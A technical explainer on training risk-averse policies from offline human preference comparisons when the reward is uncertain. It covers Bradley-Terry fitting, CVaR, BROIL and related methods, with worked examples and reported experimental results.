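# Training Risk-Averse Policies from Offline Preference Data When the Reward Is Uncertain

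## Why the highest average reward can be the wrong target

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer system to make a series of decisions, where each decision changes the situation that the next one starts from. The situation at a given moment is the state: a robot's position and speed, say, or the text of a conversation so far. In each state the system takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state, often with some chance involved. A policy is the rule for choosing actions; formally, it gives a probability to every available action in every state. A reward function attaches a number to each state and action. One run of a policy from start to finish produces a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions, and the sum of the rewards along it is the return. Many methods shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1:

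R(τ) = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

The usual goal is the policy with the highest expected return, meaning the average over all the trajectories that the policy could produce.

A board game has an obvious reward function, but nobody can write down a complete one for a chatbot or a robot that works among people. Preference-based reinforcement learning gets around this by having people compare two trajectories, or short segments of them, and choose the better one. In the offline version, all the recordings and answers are collected before training starts, and the system learns without acting in the environment or getting new answers from people. This suits settings where trial and error is dangerous or human labels are expensive, but it leaves no way to check a doubtful answer.

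### From comparisons to a policy

Most offline methods work in two stages, according to *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes an alternative. The first stage uses human comparisons to fit a reward model, a function that assigns rewards to states and actions. The second runs an offline reinforcement learning algorithm on the predicted rewards. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes the typical data as a small set of trajectories with preference labels and a much larger set without labels. The reward model estimates a reward for every step in the larger set, and the policy learns from these estimates as if they were part of the original data.

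The first stage needs some assumption about how rewards produce answers. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which is older than its name. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, traces it to Zermelo in 1929, with Bradley and Terry rediscovering it in 1952. For two trajectories i and j with returns R(i) and R(j), the model sets

P(i preferred to j) = exp(R(i)) / (exp(R(i)) + exp(R(j)))

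This probability depends only on the gap R(i) − R(j). A gap of zero gives a coin flip, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Fitting the reward model means choosing the parameters that make the recorded answers most probable. If w(i, j) is the number of times people preferred i to j, the fit maximises

the sum over all pairs of w(i, j) · log P(i preferred to j)

The preference probabilities depend only on differences between returns, so adding 5 to every trajectory's return leaves them unchanged. Comparisons therefore determine returns only up to a shared constant, which is harmless when the task is to rank policies.

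### Why some rewards are close to guesses

The trouble starts with how often each trajectory gets compared. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, illustrate it with a map that has two ways to the goal. One recorded policy takes a long, predictable path and produces much the same trajectory every time. The other takes a shorter path through an area where movement is erratic, so its trajectories scatter. If people judge pairs drawn at random from the whole pool, any particular version of the scattered path comes up rarely. The short path looks better on average, yet each version of it rests on few judgements. (A neural reward model does carry evidence over between similar trajectories, so a bare count of comparisons overstates the ignorance. The argument has most force where the scattered trajectories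 really differ from one another.)

Suppose one trajectory wins 3 of 4 comparisons against a typical opponent and another wins 75 of 100. The Bradley-Terry fit gives both the same advantage in return, log 3, or about 1.1. The usual standard error is about 1.15 for the first trajectory and falls to 0.23 for the second, with more comparisons, though the formula is itself rough with only four. The first trajectory could easily be no better than its opponent, but a reward model that outputs one number cannot represent this difference in uncertainty.

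Having few comparisons can inflate a trajectory's estimated reward as well as make it less precise. Newman points out that a competitor who wins every game gets an infinite strength under the maximum-likelihood fit. A trajectory of typical quality has an even chance of going unbeaten if people compare it once, and about one chance in a million if they compare it twenty times. The infinite scores therefore go mostly to trajectories that people have rarely compared. Bounded outputs and shared parameters keep a neural reward model's scores finite, but training still pushes the scores of unbeaten trajectories upward.

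Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data. For the trajectory with four comparisons, ninety-six more would remove most of the doubt. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that remains no matter how much one learns. In Xu and colleagues' small grid world, a random move replaces the agent's intended one with probability 0.1 inside a marked corner. Even someone with a perfect map could not predict whether the next move there will be random. Human answers have this kind of randomness too. Under the Bradley-Terry model, votes between two trajectories of equal return split evenly no matter how many people one asks.

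The survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) stresses that the line between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on how one sets up the problem. For example, if the slips in the corner came from a wet floor, a system with a moisture sensor could learn to predict some of the slips that otherwise seem random.

More data may not reduce uncertainty about the reward. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives an example with two regions and one hidden bit. In the first region, every label is a fair coin flip unrelated to the bit. In the second, every label equals the bit. A learner whose data all come from the first region learns nothing about the second region's labels, however large the sample, although a single observation from the second region would reveal them. Similarly, if no recording in an offline preference dataset passes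 through some part of the environment, a thousand extra comparisons elsewhere may leave the reward there just as uncertain as before.

### Why optimisation lands on the overestimates

The second stage of the pipeline normally ignores this uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) objects that, once the reward model exists, the agent treats predicted rewards as the truth. Some predictions are too high and others too low, and these errors would cancel if the policy were chosen at random. But an optimiser chooses the policy with the highest estimate, and an estimate is more likely to be the highest if its error is positive.

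Suppose ten routes are all truly worth 5. The estimates from the comparisons have normally distributed errors, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for nine routes and 3 for the tenth. Choosing the highest estimate then selects the tenth route about 46% of the time, and when it does, that estimate is too high by about 2.6 on average. If the tenth route were truly worth 4, making it the worst of the ten, it would still be selected about a third of the time.

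Sequential problems add another source of error, because an algorithm can stitch parts of different recorded trajectories into a path that nobody recorded. Tu and colleagues give a toy example. The data contain a good trajectory from a starting state through state 3 to state 5, and a poor one from the same start through state 4 to state 6. A third trajectory starts elsewhere and goes through state 4 to state 5. The reward model assigns its last step a reward of 3, but the true reward is 2. This error alone makes the stitched path, from the original start through state 4 to state 5, look better than the good trajectory, although it is worse. None of the human labels in the example compares the stitched path with anything.

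An online learner can partly correct an overestimated reward because its policy goes where the reward is overestimated, people see what happens there, and their next comparisons lower the estimate. An offline learner can't do this because its data is fixed. In the paper on their OPRIDE algorithm, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) add that preference labels make the problem worse than usual because they are binary and few. They also explain that even with correct rewards, a new policy may visit states and actions in very different proportions from the recorded data, and value estimates can be far off where that data is sparse.

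Part of this problem is estimation error, which someone indifferent to risk would also want to fix. Shrinking weakly supported estimates toward the average would remove much of the tenth route's false appeal. But even a correctly estimated average can be a poor target. In a simulated driving task from *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), full acceleration earned the most on average but brought an occasional penalty. The learner that maximised expected return accelerated fully, and it had the highest mean return of the methods compared but the worst results in the lower tail. A second learner accounted for the tail but assumed that returns were normally distributed. It underestimated their spread and also chose full acceleration. A third learned the whole distribution of returns and kept the car below the speed threshold for the penalty.

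### Measuring the bad tail

Suppose a policy must choose between two routes. Route A returns 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, while Route B always returns 6. The means are 7 and 6, so a policy that maximises expected return takes A. If the trip repeats a thousand times and gains and losses simply add up, A is the sensible choice, and taking B would give up about 1,000 points. But if −20 stands for a wrecked robot or an injured person, the average hides the outcome that matters most.

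The α-quantile of a return X is the smallest value x for which the probability of X ≤ x is at least α. In finance, the corresponding figure for losses is called value at risk. The quantile marks where the tail begins but doesn't measure how bad the outcomes in the tail are. At α = 0.2, route A has a quantile of 10, because only a tenth of its outcomes fall below that. The quantile would still be 10 if the penalty for a crash were 2,000 instead of 20. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, list other defects. The value at risk of two combined portfolios can exceed the sum of their separate values at risk, and value at risk can have many local optima, which makes it hard to optimise.

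For returns, conditional value at risk (CVaR) at risk level α is the mean of the worst α fraction of outcomes, so α = 1 gives the ordinary expectation and smaller values average only the worse outcomes. Rockafellar and Uryasev worked with losses and defined the level as the fraction of outcomes left out of the average, so their 0.90 corresponds to α = 0.1 here. At α = 0.1, the worst tenth of route A's outcomes is the crash, so its CVaR is −20, while B's is 6. At α = 0.2, the worst fifth of A's outcomes is half crashes and half good trips, so its CVaR is −5. This second calculation includes only some of the good trips, even though they all have the same return. The 1999 paper doesn't cover this case because it assumed continuous distributions, but the later article *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* gives the theory for discrete ones.

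Sorting outcomes and averaging the worst is easy on paper and clumsy inside a learning algorithm. Rockafellar and Uryasev's main contribution was a formula that avoids it. For returns it reads

CVaR = max over b of { b − E[(b − X)⁺] / α }

where (b − X)⁺ is the shortfall of X below the threshold b, or zero if there is none. Raising b slightly adds that amount to the first term. It also increases the shortfall of every outcome already below b, which costs P(X < b)/α times as much. Raising b pays until a fraction α of the outcomes lies below it, so the best threshold is the α-quantile itself. Value at risk comes out as a by-product, and because the formula contains only an ordinary expectation, an algorithm can estimate it from samples.

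For route A, the best threshold is b = 10 for any α of 0.1 or more. The shortfall is then 30 with probability 0.1, which averages to 3, so the CVaR is 10 − 3/α. Route B's CVaR is 6 over the same range. The two CVaRs are equal when 3/α = 4, at α = 0.75.

| Risk level α | CVaR of route A | CVaR of route B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −20 | 6 | B |
| 0.25 | −2 | 6 | B |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6 | B |
| 0.75 | 6 | 6 | tie |
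| 0.9 | 6.67 | 6 | A |
| 1 | 7 | 6 | A |

A second formula gives the same numbers and makes α easier to interpret. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, state it as

CVaR = inf over q of E[qX], with 0 ≤ q ≤ 1/α and E[q] = 1

Here q is a set of weights on the outcomes. The weights must average 1, and no outcome may count for more than 1/α times its normal share. The infimum is the lowest average return that any such weighting can give. Xu and colleagues print a supremum instead, which is right for costs but would average the best outcomes if X is a return.

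At α = 0.5 the largest weight is 2, so the crash on route A counts as if its probability were 0.2 instead of 0.1, and the route's average falls to 4. The two routes tie at α = 0.75, where the largest weight is 4/3. The crash then counts as if its probability were about 0.133, and route A's average is exactly 6. So a designer who sets α = 0.5 rejects route A because it would be worse than route B if crashes were twice as common as estimated.

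## Choosing which uncertainty the policy should avoid

CVaR measures the bad tail of a random quantity. In the examples so far, that quantity was the return of a trip with known rewards, so all the randomness came from the environment. When people's comparisons are the only evidence about the reward, a designer must first choose this quantity.

As before, route A returns 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. A second route never goes wrong, but it crosses ground that people have hardly ever judged. Given the preference comparisons, there is a 90% chance that the crossing is worth 10 and a 10% chance that it is worth −20. For a single trip, the two routes have identical distributions of return. Over a thousand trips, route A's crashes average out and its total comes to about 7,000, give or take 285. The second route's total is either 10,000 or −20,000, because the true reward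 function is the same on every trip, so repetition doesn't average out the uncertainty about it.

Write v(π, r) for the expected return of policy π if the reward function is r, averaged over all the chance in the environment and in the policy itself. Four objectives are in use:

| Objective | Score of policy π | Uncertainty it counts | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR over reward functions | CVaR of v(π, R), with R random | the reward only | a probability for each reward function |
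| CVaR over episodes | CVaR of the return of one episode | chance in the environment and policy, plus the reward if R is random too | the whole distribution of returns |
| Worst-case reward | lowest v(π, r) in a plausible set | the reward only | a set, without probabilities |
| Deviation penalty | mean − k × standard deviation | whatever the deviation measures | a mean and a standard deviation |

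CVaR over reward functions gives route A a score of 7 at every α, because there is only one reward function to consider for that route and its expected return under that function is 7. At α = 0.1, the same measure gives the unjudged route −20, while CVaR over episodes gives both routes −20. If the policy will run many times and its crashes are tolerable, the remaining danger is a wrong reward, so CVaR over reward functions is the suitable measure. If one crash would end the project, the designer needs CVaR over episodes.

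### Counting chance and ignorance together

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022) argue in *One Risk to Rule Them All* against separating uncertainty due to randomness in the environment from uncertainty due to limited knowledge of it. Their algorithm, 1R2R, learns an ensemble of models of the environment from recorded data and trains the policy on simulated steps. At each step, it samples possible next states from the ensemble and chooses one, making those with low value more likely to be chosen. This penalises variation in the next state whether it comes from randomness in the environment or from differences between the models. In the simplest case, each model's prediction has standard deviation σ_A and the models' means have standard deviation σ_E. The variance of the next state's value is then proportional to σ_A² + σ_E².

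In Rigter and colleagues' one-step illustration, the policy chooses a single action on a continuous scale. Maximizing an ordinary value function gives the action 1, which lies outside the recorded data. Among the recorded actions, 0.4 has the best average outcome, but −0.35, where outcomes vary less, has the best CVaR at α = 0.1. An offline policy has to stay near its data, and aversion to epistemic uncertainty keeps it there without a separate mechanism. When Rigter and colleagues replaced the ensemble with a single model, which left only aleatoric risk to avoid, training became unstable on some datasets. Because a single α controls aversion to both kinds of uncertainty, a designer cannot choose to accept aleatoric risk while avoiding epistemic uncertainty.

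When mixing includes uncertainty about the reward, an episode's return reflects that uncertainty only if the learner draws one reward function and keeps it until the episode ends. Suppose the estimated reward at each of 100 steps has an error with a standard deviation of 1. If the same error affects every step, the error in the return has a standard deviation of 100. If the learner instead draws an independent error at each step, most of the errors cancel and the standard deviation drops to 10.

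A further choice is between static CVaR, which is computed on the whole episode's return, and a tail measure reapplied at every step. Suppose each of two steps loses 10 with probability 0.1, independently. The total is −20 with probability 0.01 and −10 with probability 0.18, so static CVaR at α = 0.1 is −11. Reapplied at each step, the same α gives −20, because only the worst tenth of outcomes counts at both steps. 1R2R uses the stepwise form. Static CVaR can make an action look safer at one moment than at another, and its best policy may depend on what has already happened in the episode. The stepwise form avoids both problems and keeps the policy near its data at every step. But Rigter and colleagues concede that it is unclear how to evaluate a policy with the stepwise form, so they report static CVaR.

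### Blending the mean with the tail

CVaR over reward functions isolates the doubt that comes from having too few comparisons. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, made it into a practical objective called BROIL:

λ · E[v(π, R)] + (1 − λ) · CVaR[v(π, R)]

The weight λ runs from 0, where only the tail counts, to 1, where only the mean does. (Their α is the fraction left out of the tail, so their 0.95 is 0.05 here.)

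Suppose three reward functions fit the comparisons equally well. Policy A (unrelated to route A) is worth 10, 10 and −5 under them, and policy B is worth 4 under each. Policy A has the higher mean, 5 against 4. At α = 1/3, the tail is the single worst reward function, so the CVaR is −5 for policy A and 4 for policy B. With weight λ on the mean and 1 − λ on the CVaR, policy A scores 5λ − 5(1 − λ) = 10λ − 5 and policy B always scores 4, so policy A scores higher only when λ is above 0.9.

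Any λ below 0.9 rejects policy A, which has the higher mean, even though 0.9 sounds only mildly cautious. The reweighting view of CVaR explains why. At λ = 0.9, the objective is an average that gives the third reward function a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.33, and the other two 0.3 each. Policy A's average under those weights is exactly 4. Its mean was only 1 higher than the other policy's, so a small shift toward the bad hypothesis is enough to cancel the advantage.

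When the dynamics are known and there are finitely many states and actions, a linear programme finds the best policy exactly. The trick is to optimise visits instead of the policy. Let u(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. The expected return under any reward function is the sum of u(s, a) · r(s, a), which is linear in u. The CVaR formula from the previous section is almost linear too, and one extra variable zᵢ per reward function, standing for the shortfall below the threshold b, removes the kink. With pᵢ for the probability of reward function rᵢ and vᵢ for the return under it, the programme is to maximise

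λ · Σ pᵢ vᵢ + (1 − λ) · (b − Σ pᵢ zᵢ / α)

subject to

- zᵢ ≥ b − vᵢ and zᵢ ≥ 0 for every reward function
- u(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action
- visits to each state = its starting probability + γ × the expected arrivals from other visits

Dividing u(s, a) by the total visits to s gives the probability of taking action a in s. The paper's appendix has a plus sign in front of the shortfall term, which would reward shortfalls, but the main text has the correct sign. A grid of 3,600 states took about two minutes on a laptop.

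In one of the paper's test problems, a factory can either replace a machine's parts or let the machine age. Ageing costs little on average, but its possible cost has a long tail that grows with wear. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from a prior and set α = 0.01, so the tail held the 20 reward functions under which a given policy did worst. The policy with λ = 1 never replaced anything. The policy with λ = 0 always replaced parts in the most worn of the four states and sometimes replaced them in the second and third.

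A cautious policy can reduce its risk by randomising when the reward function is uncertain. Suppose there are two equally likely reward functions. One action is worth 10 under the first and 0 under the second, and another action is worth 0 under the first and 10 under the second. Either action alone has a worst case of 0, but choosing between them with a coin flip has an expected return of 5 under both reward functions. The coin flip therefore improves CVaR over reward functions. It doesn't improve CVaR over episodes, because each episode still ends with 10 or 0. *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* prefers deterministic policies on the ground that added randomness runs against risk aversion, which is correct for its objective, the tail over episodes.

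BROIL also has a relative version that replaces v(π, R) with v(π, R) − v(π₀, R), where π₀ is a reference policy such as the demonstrator's. In a second test, the demonstration crossed only white cells of a grid, so the penalty for red cells stayed unclear. The risk-neutral policy took a shortcut through red cells. The relative version with λ = 0 avoided red cells. The absolute version with λ = 0 still crossed one, because white cells probably carried a penalty too and a detour would cross more of them.

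BROIL beat two older methods in this test on both the mean and CVaR. But the scores came from the same distribution of reward functions that BROIL had optimised against, so the result confirms that the optimisation works but gives little evidence about performance under a true reward.

### Reward hypotheses from comparisons

BROIL takes its reward functions and their probabilities as given. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman et al., 2020) infers them from pairwise preferences with a method called Bayesian REX. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of each recorded answer under a candidate reward function. The product of these probabilities and the reward function's prior probability gives its posterior probability, up to a constant. A random walk called Markov chain Monte Carlo then draws samples from the posterior. Each step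 proposes a small change to the current reward function and accepts it if the posterior probability rises. Otherwise, it accepts the change with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior probability to the old.

A neural network has too many parameters for this, so Bayesian REX trains the network first and then freezes everything except the last layer. The reward of a state becomes w · f(s), where f(s) is a short list of learned features and w is a list of weights. The return of a trajectory is w times the sum of its features. The computer calculates this sum once and stores it, so each step of the walk takes only a few multiplications. With 66 preference labels, 100,000 samples took about five minutes on a laptop. Older Bayesian methods that infer rewards from demonstrations have to solve a reinforcement learning problem for every proposal, which takes more than ten hours per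 sample for an Atari game. However, Bayesian REX ignores uncertainty about the frozen features, so if they leave out something people care about, every sampled reward leaves it out too.

The samples also need a common scale. A sample with rewards ten times larger than the rest would dominate the tail, so Brown and colleagues normalise every weight vector to length 1 before comparing policies.

A subtler problem is that comparisons leave open a constant shared by all returns under a reward function. This does no harm with one reward function, but CVaR compares returns across reward functions, and each can have a different constant. In the three-hypothesis example, add 100 to every return under the third reward function. The probability of every human answer stays the same, but policy A is now worth 10, 10 and 95, and policy B is worth 4, 4 and 104. At α = 1/3, A's CVaR is 10 and B's is 4,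 so the cautious choice switches from B to A. A prior or a normalisation will fix the constants, but by convention, not from evidence. The relative version of BROIL avoids this problem because the constants cancel. Measured against policy B, policy A scores 6, 6 and −9 both before and after the change. This is a good reason to score policies against a reference when using preference data.

### The policy-gradient version

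Most problems of interest have continuous states and unknown dynamics, which rules out the linear programme. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, optimise the same objective by small improvements to a neural policy. Each round of their algorithm, PG-BROIL, goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record a batch of trajectories.
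2. Score the batch under every reward function rᵢ and average the scores to estimate vᵢ.
3. Find the threshold b that maximises b − Σ pᵢ (b − vᵢ)⁺ / α. This expression is made of straight pieces that meet only at the values vᵢ, so it is enough to try each vᵢ in turn.
4. Give reward function rᵢ the weight pᵢ · (λ + (1 − λ)/α) if vᵢ is at or below the threshold, and pᵢ · λ if it is above.
5. For each action in the batch, add up its advantages under all the reward functions with these weights, and make actions with a positive total more likely. (An action's advantage is how much better it is than the policy's average in that state.)

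Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary training on the mean reward, while λ = 0 improves the policy only under the reward functions where it currently does badly. As the policy improves under those, other reward functions may replace them in the tail.

The fourth step has a flaw when there are few reward functions. The reward function at the threshold may belong only partly to the tail, but the rule counts it in full. For policy A at α = 1/3, thresholds of −5 and 10 tie because both give the correct CVaR of −5. If the search returns −5, the update uses only the third reward function, as it should. If it returns 10, all three count equally, and the update follows the mean with a larger step. Javed and colleagues kept 20 posterior samples, so the same tie arises every time at α = 0.05, which they used in one experiment below. Counting only the part of the threshold reward function that belongs to the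 tail would fix this. They report that training sometimes became unstable for λ near 0 and suspect that the abrupt in-or-out weighting was the cause. The entropic risk measure, which is smoother, gave similar results.

In the first experiments, the designers wrote down the reward distribution themselves. In one, a point-shaped robot headed for a goal past grey terrain of unknown value. Each step on the terrain was worth −500 or −40 with probability 0.05 each, 0 with probability 0.2, 40 with probability 0.3 and 50 with probability 0.4. The average is +5, so a risk-neutral robot should enter. (The printed formula has the wrong sign for this term, but it is clear from the text that positive values are good.) With high λ the robot drove straight through, at λ = 0.45 it partly avoided the terrain, and with low λ it took a longer path around. The policy for λ = 0 had a worse mean and a worse CVaR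 than the policy for λ = 0.2. An exact optimiser of CVaR would not produce this result, so it is a sign of the instability.

The more relevant experiments started from preferences. In TrashBot, a robot had to collect rubbish and stay out of a grey border. It learned from three comparisons between human-driven trajectories. In Reacher, a robot arm had to reach a target, and it learned from five comparisons. None of the recorded trajectories entered a region that was in the arm's way during testing. The table gives averages per episode.

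| Method | TrashBot: rubbish collected | TrashBot: steps in grey border | Reacher: steps in unknown region | Reacher: steps at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning (copies actions) | 3.4 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 39.9 |
| GAIL (matches demonstrated behaviour) | 2.2 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| RAIL (GAIL with CVaR over episodes) | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| Single most likely reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 28.4 | 16.8 |
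| Mean reward from Bayesian REX | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

The Reacher result matches the theory's prediction. The posterior weight on the unknown region ranged from −1 to +1. Its mean and most likely value both happened to be positive, so policies trained on them entered the region, while the PG-BROIL policy avoided it. The PG-BROIL policy also spent more steps at the target than the policy trained on the mean reward (102.0 against 94.5), but this difference is small relative to the standard deviations of 60 and 70.

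The TrashBot result is more surprising because the cautious policy also collected the most rubbish. In all the good demonstrations, the agent spent its time on white ground, so the comparisons couldn't separate the value of being there from the value of collecting rubbish. The most likely reward function gave a small reward for being on white ground, and its policy mostly idled there. The mean reward function rewarded both about equally. Many posterior samples put a negative weight on white ground, so a policy that has to do well under those samples gains nothing by idling there. In a third task, the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL learned from three comparisons and scored 23.9, while the other methods scored between −15.0 and 1.7.

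RAIL's poor results are consistent with the view that avoiding bad luck does not solve the problem of an ambiguous reward, but this is weak evidence because RAIL differs from PG-BROIL in many other ways. Javed and colleagues report that the best λ was 0.8 for TrashBot and 0.3 for Boxing, and they used 0.15 for Reacher. These values vary widely, and finding them required trials in the environment. A separate TrashBot run in their appendix gave a less favorable result, with 9.2 pieces of rubbish collected but 2.0 steps spent in the grey border.

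PG-BROIL as published uses a fixed set of comparisons but runs the latest policy in the environment at the start of every round, so it is not an offline method. On TrashBot this took 50 rounds of 4,000 steps, or 200,000 steps in all. An offline version would have to estimate each vᵢ from recorded data, which would bring back the extrapolation errors described in the previous section. Xu and colleagues' offline method, UA-PbRL, instead applies CVaR to a learned distribution of returns.

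### When a standard deviation is enough

Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation is the cheapest way to be cautious, and for a normal distribution it is the same thing as CVaR. Let φ be the density of a standard normal variable and Φ its cumulative distribution function. The worst fraction α of outcomes lies below z = Φ⁻¹(α). The derivative of φ(x) is −xφ(x), so integrating xφ(x) up to z gives −φ(z), and dividing by α gives the mean of the tail. For a normal variable with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

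CVaR = μ − kσ, with k = φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α

Rigter and colleagues derive this form for the value of the next state. The multiplier k is 0.80 at α = 0.5, 1.40 at 0.2, 1.75 at 0.1 and 2.06 at 0.05.

The equivalence holds exactly for CVaR over reward functions if the reward is linear in its features and the posterior over the weights is normal, because every policy's expected return is then normal too. BROIL's two settings then act as one, since the blend equals μ − (1 − λ)kσ and they affect it only through (1 − λ)k. For example, λ = 0.5 and α = 0.05 give the same policy as pure CVaR at α of about 0.36. A posterior from a handful of comparisons, with weights scaled to length 1, is unlikely to be close to normal.

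The equivalence fails for skewed distributions, where the normal formula can give a CVaR that is too high or too low. Route A has a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 9. At α = 0.1 the formula gives −8.8 when the true CVaR is −20, so it understates how bad the rare crash is. At α = 0.5 it gives about −0.2 when the true value is 4, so it makes the worse half of outcomes look worse than it is.

In the driving task from *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the learner that assumed normal returns had a CVaR of 15.8 at α = 0.1, barely above the risk-neutral learner's 15.6. Both had a mean of 79.8. The learner that used the full distribution had a mean and a CVaR of 48.0.

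A standard deviation also counts unexpectedly good outcomes as risk. Suppose a policy is worth 0 with probability 0.9 and 30 with probability 0.1. Its mean is 3 and its standard deviation is 9, so with k = 1.75 its score is about −12.8. A policy that is certain to be worth −1 scores higher, although it is worse in every possible case. CVaR never ranks a policy higher when it is worse in every case, because raising some outcomes cannot lower the average of the worst ones. The deviation penalty is therefore safest when k is small or the spread is roughly symmetric. It remains popular for large models, including language models, because it needs only the mean and the standard deviation.

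### The worst case and its defenders

A worst-case objective ignores how probable each reward function is, so a single improbable one can determine which policy it selects. If we add a fourth reward function to the earlier example, with a probability of 0.001, under which policy A is worth 0 and policy B is worth −20, B's worst case falls from 4 to −20. A's stays at −5, so the worst-case objective switches to A. At α = 1/3, B's CVaR falls only to 3.93 and B is still selected, because CVaR limits how much weight any one reward function can receive.

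In the BROIL paper, Brown and colleagues argue against worst-case objectives using the examples of a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway and a cleaning robot that avoids a patch of red floor in case it is lava. Their experimental evidence is that LPAL, a worst-case method from 2008, avoided red cells in the red-and-white grid but wandered, often without finishing quickly. This comparison puts LPAL at a disadvantage, because the original version assumes that it is known in advance which features are good and which are bad, and Brown and colleagues removed that assumption. The adversary could then choose a reward that penalised any departure from the demonstrator's behaviour, even an improvement, so the best possible response was to imitate the demonstrator exactly.

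A criterion can be too cautious even when it is much less strict than optimising for the worst case. In the Bayesian REX paper, Brown and colleagues scored policies by the 5th percentile of their return over the posterior. In the Atari game Beam Rider, this correctly rejected a policy that did nothing. That policy survived for nearly 100,000 steps and had the highest predicted mean, 102.5, against 57.6 for the best ordinary policy, but its 5th percentile was −1,557 and its true score was 0. In Breakout, the same criterion favoured the wrong policy. The policy trained on the most probable reward function had a true score of 401, about ten times the next best, but its 5th percentile was −370. A policy that never released the ball scored 0 and had a 5th percentile of 1.0. No demonstration had scored above 32, so the posterior left it uncertain whether hitting the upper bricks was good. Adding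 one ranked trajectory from each of the two policies corrected both estimates, but an offline learner cannot get new trajectories or judgements.

Still, a worst-case objective needs only a set of plausible reward functions, while CVaR also needs credible probabilities in the tail. After three or five comparisons, those probabilities come largely from the prior. If the set contains the true reward function, the policy's true value is at least its worst-case score, whatever the probabilities inside the set. Most proofs about pessimistic methods start from this guarantee.

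Requiring each member of the set to fit the data can keep out far-fetched ones. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does this for the dynamics. It fits a model to recorded transitions by maximum likelihood and keeps every alternative whose average log-likelihood is within a fixed margin of the fitted model's. A similar set for rewards would exclude any function that explains the comparisons much worse than the best fit. The lava hypothesis would remain in the set only if no comparison bore on red floors, in which case the uncertainty about them would be real.

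Taking the worst case of the difference between a policy's score and a reference policy's score also partly prevents paralysis. The reference scores 0 under every reward function, so the optimiser never has to settle for a policy that does worse than the reference under some reward function in the set. If the reference driver merges and the plausible rewards value arriving, a car that never merges scores below 0, so the optimiser rejects it. For offline data, the natural reference is the recorded behaviour, because the comparisons cover it best. A large set of plausible rewards then pushes the policy toward copying that behaviour, as it did with the modified LPAL. This is a poor result if the recorded behaviour is poor, but a much milder failure than not moving.

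## Learning a reward distribution from comparisons

CVaR requires a probability distribution, but comparisons supply only wins and losses. Bayesian REX obtains a distribution by sampling the weights of a network's last layer. UA-PbRL, the offline method of Xu and colleagues, uses each trajectory's record of wins and losses to form a probability distribution over how often it would beat an average trajectory. This distribution limits extreme reward estimates. A neural network then learns to output a mean and a spread for the reward at every step.

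### Why an unbeaten trajectory has no best estimate

Suppose trajectory X has won all 3 of its comparisons, each against a trajectory with a return of 0. If X's return is r, the probability of this record under the Bradley-Terry model is (e^r / (e^r + 1))³. That is 0.125 at r = 0, 0.68 at r = 2 and 0.98 at r = 5. The probability keeps rising with r, so the maximum likelihood estimate of an unbeaten trajectory's return is infinite.

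Newman's general condition is that a maximum exists only if a chain of wins leads from every competitor to every other. X fails this condition because nothing has beaten it, so no chain can end there. Newman removed three animals from a record of contests among 66 vervet monkeys so that the dataset would meet the condition. Removing unbeaten trajectories from a preference dataset would be a poor way to look for good behaviour, because those trajectories may be the best ones.

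He traces the problem to maximum likelihood's implicit assumption that every real value of r is equally plausible before the data arrive. Any finite range then holds a negligible share of the probability, and "all but a vanishing fraction" of it lies on arbitrarily large values. (Xu and colleagues repeat the explanation but drop the words "all but", which reverses its meaning.) A prior that makes huge rewards implausible solves the problem.

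### Turning votes into a belief

To fix the constant that comparisons leave open, Xu and colleagues follow Newman and make the returns of all trajectories sum to zero. An average trajectory then has a return of 0, and a trajectory with return r beats it with probability

φ = e^r / (e^r + 1), which is the same as r = log(φ / (1 − φ))

The return is therefore the log-odds of beating an average trajectory.

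A belief about φ is easier to handle than a belief about r because φ lies between 0 and 1. The usual choice is a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to φ^(a−1) · (1 − φ)^(b−1). (Xu and colleagues call the parameters α and β, but this report uses α for the risk level.) Beta(1, 1) is flat. Each win adds 1 to a, and each loss adds 1 to b. The distribution narrows as votes accumulate.

X has 3 wins out of 3, which gives Beta(4, 1). A second trajectory, Y, has 60 wins out of 100 against average opponents, which gives Beta(61, 41). The mean log-odds are 1.83 for X and 0.40 for Y, so a learner that maximises expected return chooses X. But under Beta(4, 1) the probability that φ is below x is x⁴, so X has a 1 in 16 chance of being worse than average (φ < 0.5), and the worst tenth of its distribution lies below φ = 0.56. The mean log-odds in the worst tenth are about −0.2 for X and about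 0.05 for Y, so CVaR at α = 0.1 ranks Y above X.

This example shows what the method should achieve, though it is not in the paper. The reversal requires fairly strong risk aversion, since X stays ahead at any α above about 0.19.

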